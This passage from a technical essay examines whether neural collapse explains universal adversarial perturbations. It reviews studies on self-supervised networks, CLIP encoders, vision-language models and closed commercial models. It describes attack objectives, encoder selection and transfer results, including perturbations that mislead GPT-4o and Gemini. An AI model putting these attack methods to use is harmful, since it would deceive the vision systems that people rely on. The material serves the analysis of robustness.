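Networks trained without class labels offer an indirect test of the collapse account. Papyan and colleagues defined neural collapse in terms of the means of labelled classes, and training without labels does not directly encourage it. If collapse were the essential reason for universal perturbations, these networks should be much harder to fool with a single perturbation.

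### Training without class labels

Self-supervised training takes its task from the images themselves. In the contrastive version, the trainer makes two altered copies of every photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it. The network learns to give the two copies similar features and to give different photographs dissimilar ones. If one copy has the features $z$ and its partner has $z^+$, the loss is

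$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_k)/\tau)} ,$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is usually the cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a scaling constant, and the sum covers the partner and copies of the other photographs in the batch.

This loss works against label-based collapse. Suppose the batch contains a cat, its altered copy, a second cat and a truck, and $\tau=0.1$. The first cat has a similarity of 0.9 to its copy and 0.1 to the truck. If its similarity to the second cat is also 0.9, the loss is 0.69. If that similarity drops to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02. Training therefore pushes the two cats apart, whereas cross-entropy with labels would pull them together.

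The closest counterpart to variability collapse would be for all altered copies of one photograph to have the same features, with every photograph forming its own class. ImageNet's training set has 1.28 million photographs, and a simplex with that many corners can't fit into the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50's last-layer feature. (Researchers in this field also use the word "collapse" for a failure in which the network gives every image the same features. That has nothing to do with neural collapse.)

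To use a self-supervised network as a classifier, researchers usually freeze the feature extractor and train only a linear layer on labelled images, a procedure called linear evaluation. Because this training doesn't change the features, those of images in the same class must already lie fairly close together for the linear layer to work.

Some forms of clustering are weaker than neural collapse. *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) distinguishes variability collapse from a condition that only requires each feature to lie closer to its own class mean than to any other. In the three-class triangle with means of length 1, a feature can be up to 0.86 from its mean in any direction and still meet this condition. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proposes an intermediate form, in which features collapse only along the directions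 that separate the classes. For example, with two class means at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, the features could spread widely along the second coordinate.

The repaired collapse argument requires collapse only along the directions between class means, because spread in other directions doesn't change the length of the shift an attacker needs. A universal perturbation that fools a self-supervised network is therefore evidence against the claim that strict neural collapse is necessary. Refuting the repaired argument would also require measuring the spread along the directions between class means.

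### Seven self-supervised networks and a supervised one

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared eight ResNet-50 networks, all pre-trained on ImageNet's training images. Only one of them had used the labels. The other seven came from different self-supervised methods:

- SimCLR and MoCoV3 use the contrastive loss.
- BYOL and DINO train one branch of a network to match the output of another, and treat the branches differently so that they don't settle on a constant output.
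- SwAV sorts images into clusters that it forms during training.
- Barlow Twins and VICReg discourage different entries of the feature vector from carrying the same information.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* reports results for 16 universal and 18 image-specific attacks on each network. The universal attacks included FG-UAP, the 2016 algorithm, the singular vectors of Khrulkov and Oseledets, UAP-EPGD and three variants of L4A. The percentages in the table come from the paper's supplementary material. The relative drop is the average share of its clean accuracy that a network loses under the universal attacks.

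| Network | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy, universal attacks | Relative drop | Accuracy under FG-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.13 | 37.99 | 50 | 1.89 |
| SwAV | 75.27 | 37.83 | 50 | 2.17 |
| SimCLR | 68.90 | 38.25 | 44 | 1.03 |
| DINO | 75.28 | 41.88 | 44 | 2.30 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.20 | 40.24 | 43 | 4.34 |
| VICReg | 71.26 | 41.30 | 42 | 1.95 |
| BYOL | 74.57 | 45.79 | 39 | 1.83 |
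| MoCoV3 | 74.57 | 47.82 | 36 | 3.08 |

The main text gives MoCoV3's drop as 38% in one place and 36% in others. The accuracies in the table yield 35.9%, so 36% is correct.

FG-UAP was the strongest universal attack on all eight networks, cutting their accuracy by between 93.9% and 98.5%. The supervised network lost no more accuracy than several of the self-supervised ones. Ye and colleagues designed the attack for layers with variability collapse, but it works just as well on features learned without labels. Its success on supervised networks is therefore poor evidence that those networks had collapsed.

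The result can't rule out a smaller effect of collapse, because every network is close to zero and none can do much worse than another. In the simplex calculation, the spread within classes matters most when the shift is near the length needed to cross the boundary, and FG-UAP's shift may have been much longer. A smaller budget might have revealed a difference between the networks. Çağatan and colleagues don't give a budget for the universal attacks, which also makes their figures hard to compare with other papers'.

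### What the averages add

The average drops favor the collapse account less than they first appear to. The two largest were those of the supervised network, which learned to group images by class, and SwAV, which learned to group them into clusters of its own. But SwAV's drop comes largely from two variants of L4A, which disturb only the lowest one or two layers, at the opposite end of the network from where collapse would be strongest. These attacks cut its accuracy to 11%, compared with about 51% for DINO and 41% for MoCoV3. Without them, SwAV's average drop is 45%, slightly less than DINO's 46%.

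The supervised network's drop is still the largest without those two attacks, at 48%. But its accuracy was the lowest of the eight networks under only one of the 16 attacks, SSP, which maximizes the change in a network's internal features. SSP reduced the supervised network's accuracy to 9.4%, compared with 23–49% for the other seven.

An average over 16 attacks also gives weak attacks the same influence as strong ones. UAP-EPGD reduced the supervised network's accuracy to 71.3%, barely below its clean accuracy. In Ban and Dong's experiments, the same attack had produced a 95% error rate on a ResNet-101, and Çağatan and colleagues used Ban and Dong's code. A real attacker would choose the most damaging pattern, and by that standard the eight networks hardly differ.

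The networks also differ in more than their use of labels, and these other differences can have a large effect. The average drop under universal attacks was 77% for the first version of MoCo, 39% for the second and 36% for the third, although all three are self-supervised. The first version was far more vulnerable than the supervised network, and the range across the three versions is about three times the gap between MoCoV3 and the supervised network.

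Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the second version's improvement over the first to a projection head, a small network of several layers between the features and the contrastive loss. Researchers discard this head before using the features for classification. This could support a broader collapse account if features directly next to the training loss are the most tightly clustered and therefore the most vulnerable, but the second version also used stronger image alterations, and nobody measured the clustering. FG-UAP reduced the accuracy of all three versions to less than 4%.

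Data augmentation seems to matter for BYOL too. Versions trained with fewer kinds of augmentation had average drops of 46% and 48%, compared with 39% for the standard version. These networks respond differently to pixel changes, and that may have little to do with how tightly their classes cluster.

Çağatan and colleagues may also have evaluated the same feature extractor twice, as Barlow Twins and as VICReg. Results for the two differ by at most 0.05 percentage points under 16 of the 18 image-specific attacks. Separately trained networks would be very unlikely to match so closely. If the extractor is the same, the gap between 4.34% and 1.95% in the FG-UAP column is mostly variation between runs, and the other differences in that column mean little.

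FG-UAP was about as effective on self-supervised vision transformers as on supervised ones. It reduced the accuracy of four transformers trained with DINO or MoCo to between 0.7% and 6.8%. The accuracy of two versions of DINOv2, a successor of DINO trained on more than 140 million images, fell to 1.3% and 1.6%.

The averages for transformers are less reliable. Under the singular-vector attack, all seven transformers in the supplement scored exactly 0.10%, the accuracy of a network that gives every ImageNet photograph the same label. The eight ResNets kept at least 61% accuracy under the same attack. A technical fault is a more likely explanation than a perfect attack on seven different networks.

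### Longer training and fine-tuning

On average, longer training appears to make self-supervised networks more secure, even if training a classifier past the point of zero error makes it less secure. The table gives percentages for MoCoV3 and SwAV after different numbers of epochs.

| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy, universal attacks | Relative drop | Accuracy under FG-UAP |
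|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 100 | 68.91 | 41.39 | 40 | 2.72 |
| MoCoV3 | 300 | 72.82 | 45.30 | 38 | 5.07 |
| MoCoV3 | 1,000 | 74.57 | 47.82 | 36 | 3.08 |
| SwAV | 100 | 72.02 | 32.93 | 54 | 1.86 |
| SwAV | 200 | 73.82 | 36.52 | 51 | 3.56 |
| SwAV | 400 | 74.57 | 39.84 | 47 | 2.29 |
| SwAV | 800 | 75.27 | 37.83 | 50 | 2.17 |

Çağatan and colleagues report that accuracy under attack rose with longer training, from 41% to 48% for MoCoV3 and from 33% to 40% for SwAV. SwAV peaked at 400 epochs and then fell by two points. About half of MoCoV3's gain reflects its better clean accuracy. If the attack had removed the same share of its accuracy after 1,000 epochs as after 100, its accuracy under attack would still have reached 44.8%. Under FG-UAP, neither network improved steadily.

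The finding is consistent with the claim that more collapse makes a network more vulnerable, since longer training without labels need not bring the features of a class closer together. But it shows that the number of epochs alone is a poor guide to a network's security. Ban and Dong observed the opposite trend when they fine-tuned a network for longer on labelled images, so the kind of training seems to matter.

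Fine-tuning may push every network towards neural collapse, because it continues training all the weights with labels. Çağatan and colleagues fine-tuned the eight networks on nine smaller collections, including aircraft, flowers, food and CIFAR-10. The average drop under universal attacks was 43%, compared with 49% when they froze the features and trained only a linear layer on the same collections. The drop was smaller after fine-tuning for all eight networks. Any tightening of the classes was therefore not enough to raise vulnerability overall. However, nobody measured whether the classes tightened, and fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers.

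The networks most vulnerable on ImageNet remained so after fine-tuning. The Pearson correlation between the drops before and after fine-tuning is 0.93 for universal attacks but 0.36 for image-specific ones. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that weaknesses to universal perturbations are more deeply encoded in a network. Fine-tuning rearranges the classes at the last layer for a new task, and Ban and Dong found that it changes the early layers least. A weakness that survives fine-tuning therefore more likely comes from the early layers than from the geometry of the original ImageNet classes.

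With only eight networks, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about 0.65 to 0.99. The correlation also depends on averaging over the nine collections, since on CIFAR-10 alone it is slightly negative. The supervised network had the smallest drop of the eight on aircraft (50%) and the largest on CIFAR-100 (70%).

After fine-tuning, FG-UAP still reduced the networks' accuracy to between 5.8% and 9.2%, averaged over the nine collections. The supervised network was in the middle at 7.2%.

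### Distances between and within classes

One measurement in the study resembles a test of neural collapse. Çağatan and colleagues computed the distances between and within classes for CIFAR-10 features before and after fine-tuning. These distances did not explain the differences in robustness between the networks.

The lack of a relation is some evidence that tight classes are not the main cause of vulnerability, but a correlation across eight networks must exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate relation. The distances also differ from NC1, which weighs spread only along the directions in which the class means differ. Even a clear relation would not have identified collapse as the cause, because the supervised network differs from the other seven in its training procedure as well as its labels.

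Comparing features with logits was more successful. For a single-step image-specific attack, they divided the logits' change in direction by the features' change in direction, and did the same for the lengths of the changes. Together the two ratios accounted for 56% of the variation in accuracy loss between networks on ImageNet, 71% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-100. With so few networks, two unrelated quantities would account for about 29% on average. After fine-tuning, the figures fell to 52% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100. When features are frozen, how strongly the linear layer passes on a disturbance may therefore partly explain why networks differ in accuracy loss, though this analysis did not include universal attacks.

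### Universal perturbations against CLIP

CLIP, a training method from 2021, relies even less on fixed classes. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images from the web. The loss is again contrastive, but each image is now paired with its caption. To classify an image, a user writes a short text naming each possible class, and the system picks the text whose output vector, or embedding, is most similar to the image's. The texts replace the weights $w_c$, and the user can choose new texts without retraining.

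*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions under which researchers expect neural collapse, including classes of equal size and noise-free labels, meaning that nearly identical features always belong to the same class. The web captions used to train CLIP meet neither condition, because some subjects are far more common than others and many different captions can fit the same picture. CLIP may still group similar images, but its training has no fixed set of classes whose means could form a simplex.

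Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a single perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, that works on many CLIP encoders at once. For each encoder, the attack uses the same kind of objective as FG-UAP, lowering the similarity between the embeddings of the clean and perturbed images. They chose this objective because it works for encoders of any design and size, and did not derive it from neural collapse. They were surprised that it performed about as well on its own as attacks designed for CLIP.

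The attack draws on a pool of up to 64 public encoders but uses only a few at each step. It gives encoder $i$ the score

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}} ,$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity above, $n_i$ counts how often the attack has used the encoder, and $n$ is the total over all encoders. It then selects the encoders with the highest scores. A high $R_i$ means that the perturbation has not yet fooled the encoder, and the second term favours encoders that the attack has rarely used. After 100 selections, an encoder with an average of 0.6 and 50 uses scores 1.03, while one with an average of 0.3 and 5 uses scores 1.66, so the attack picks the second.

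Huang, Erfani and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine other CLIP encoders and eight image datasets, measuring success as the relative drop in accuracy. A perturbation computed on one encoder caused an average drop of 48.4%. Pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders raised this to 69.2%, 73.6% and 75.6%. With the largest pool, the drop was 97.8% on CIFAR-100 and 63.4% on ImageNet. Most of the gain came from the size of the pool, since choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 still caused a 66.9% drop.

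Universal perturbations succeed on networks trained without classes, even when the attacker has no access to them. The CLIP results are stronger evidence than those for SimCLR or BYOL that the perturbations don't require strict neural collapse, because CLIP's encoders differ more from ordinary classifiers in their data and training task. The evidence is still indirect, because Huang, Erfani and colleagues did not measure how the embeddings of images in the same class cluster.

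Perturbations computed on ordinary classifiers also transferred to CLIP. A TRM-UAP pattern from GoogLeNet caused an average drop of 42.0%, and another attack that combined several classifiers reached 50.8%, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier attack designed for CLIP. The perturbations came from the attacks' published code, so their budgets may have differed. Even so, classifiers and CLIP encoders must share some sensitivity to the same pixel patterns, and that shared sensitivity can't come from a geometry that only the classifiers' training encourages.

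The patterns' appearance may offer a clue to that sensitivity. Many look like buildings mixed with nonsensical lettering, although the attack was untargeted. The encoders interpreted them as unrelated things, such as cheese-related objects. Attacks on encoders trained on satellite images and similar data produced patterns that resembled those images. This fits the idea of Zhang and colleagues that a universal perturbation acts as a strong feature of its own, with the training data determining which features are strong.

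### From encoders to systems that describe images

Large vision-language models combine an image encoder, often from CLIP, with a language model that writes captions or answers questions. Huang, Erfani and colleagues tested their perturbations on four openly available models whose image encoders were not in the attacker's pool of 64. The table shows the percentage of its normal score that each model lost. The caption score measures agreement with human descriptions of MSCOCO photographs, and the question score is accuracy on the OK-VQA and VizWiz question sets. The first figure in each cell is for a perturbation computed on one encoder, and the second is for one computed on the pool.

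| Model | Captions | OK-VQA questions | VizWiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 34.1 → 53.3 | 20.5 → 28.3 | 26.5 → 41.7 |
| LLaVA-7B | 9.4 → 29.6 | 17.8 → 31.5 | 25.7 → 40.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.3 → 28.6 | 6.2 → 17.6 | 5.7 → 4.0 |
| BLIP2 | 18.9 → 64.1 | 22.7 → 53.7 | 46.1 → 67.3 |

Performance drops less than in classification, and the drops are very uneven. A model may answer a question correctly from the wording alone, which would limit the damage a perturbed image can do. The attack's objective included no captions, questions or language model, so its effect on the text must come through the image encoder.

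*LAMP* (2026) extends this to prompts with several images. It computes universal perturbations on public models and is designed to disrupt the answer even when the attacker has altered only a few of the images. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) perturbs images and text together. It reports that transfer improves but remains limited in some settings, especially with small budgets.

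### Tests on commercial systems

*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-2.0. The attacker chooses a target image, such as a photograph of a cat, and computes one perturbation that should make the system describe any image as if it showed the target. Because the attacker can't see inside the commercial system, they compute the perturbation using several public image encoders.

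The main term in the objective is the cosine similarity between the features of the perturbed image and those of the target. This pushes the features of all images towards one direction, as FG-UAP appears to do without a specified direction. A second term compares the features of small parts of the images, giving more weight to parts that already resemble something in the target. The attack also averages over several crops of the target at each step, because a single random crop makes the gradient erratic. Averaging over $m$ independent crops reduces the gradient's variance by a factor of $m$.

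On images not used to compute the perturbation, this method's success rate exceeded that of the best earlier universal attack by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini-2.0. The perturbation budget was 16/255, larger than the 10/255 common in attacks on classifiers. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

Lu and colleagues also found that perturbations for different targets have something in common. They trained one starting pattern on many targets, then adapted it to each new one. With this start, 50 steps of adaptation worked about as well as 300 steps without it, or better. Sensitive directions in pixel space that are shared across targets would explain this, and they don't depend on how a classifier arranges its classes.

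Outsiders can't test the collapse account directly on commercial systems, because measuring collapse requires many images' features, which the companies don't release. The experiments also added the perturbation to digital image files, whereas an attacker who wants to mislead a car would have to place a physical pattern where its cameras can see it. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (April 2026) reported that no earlier work had evaluated universal attacks on driving systems built on vision-language models.
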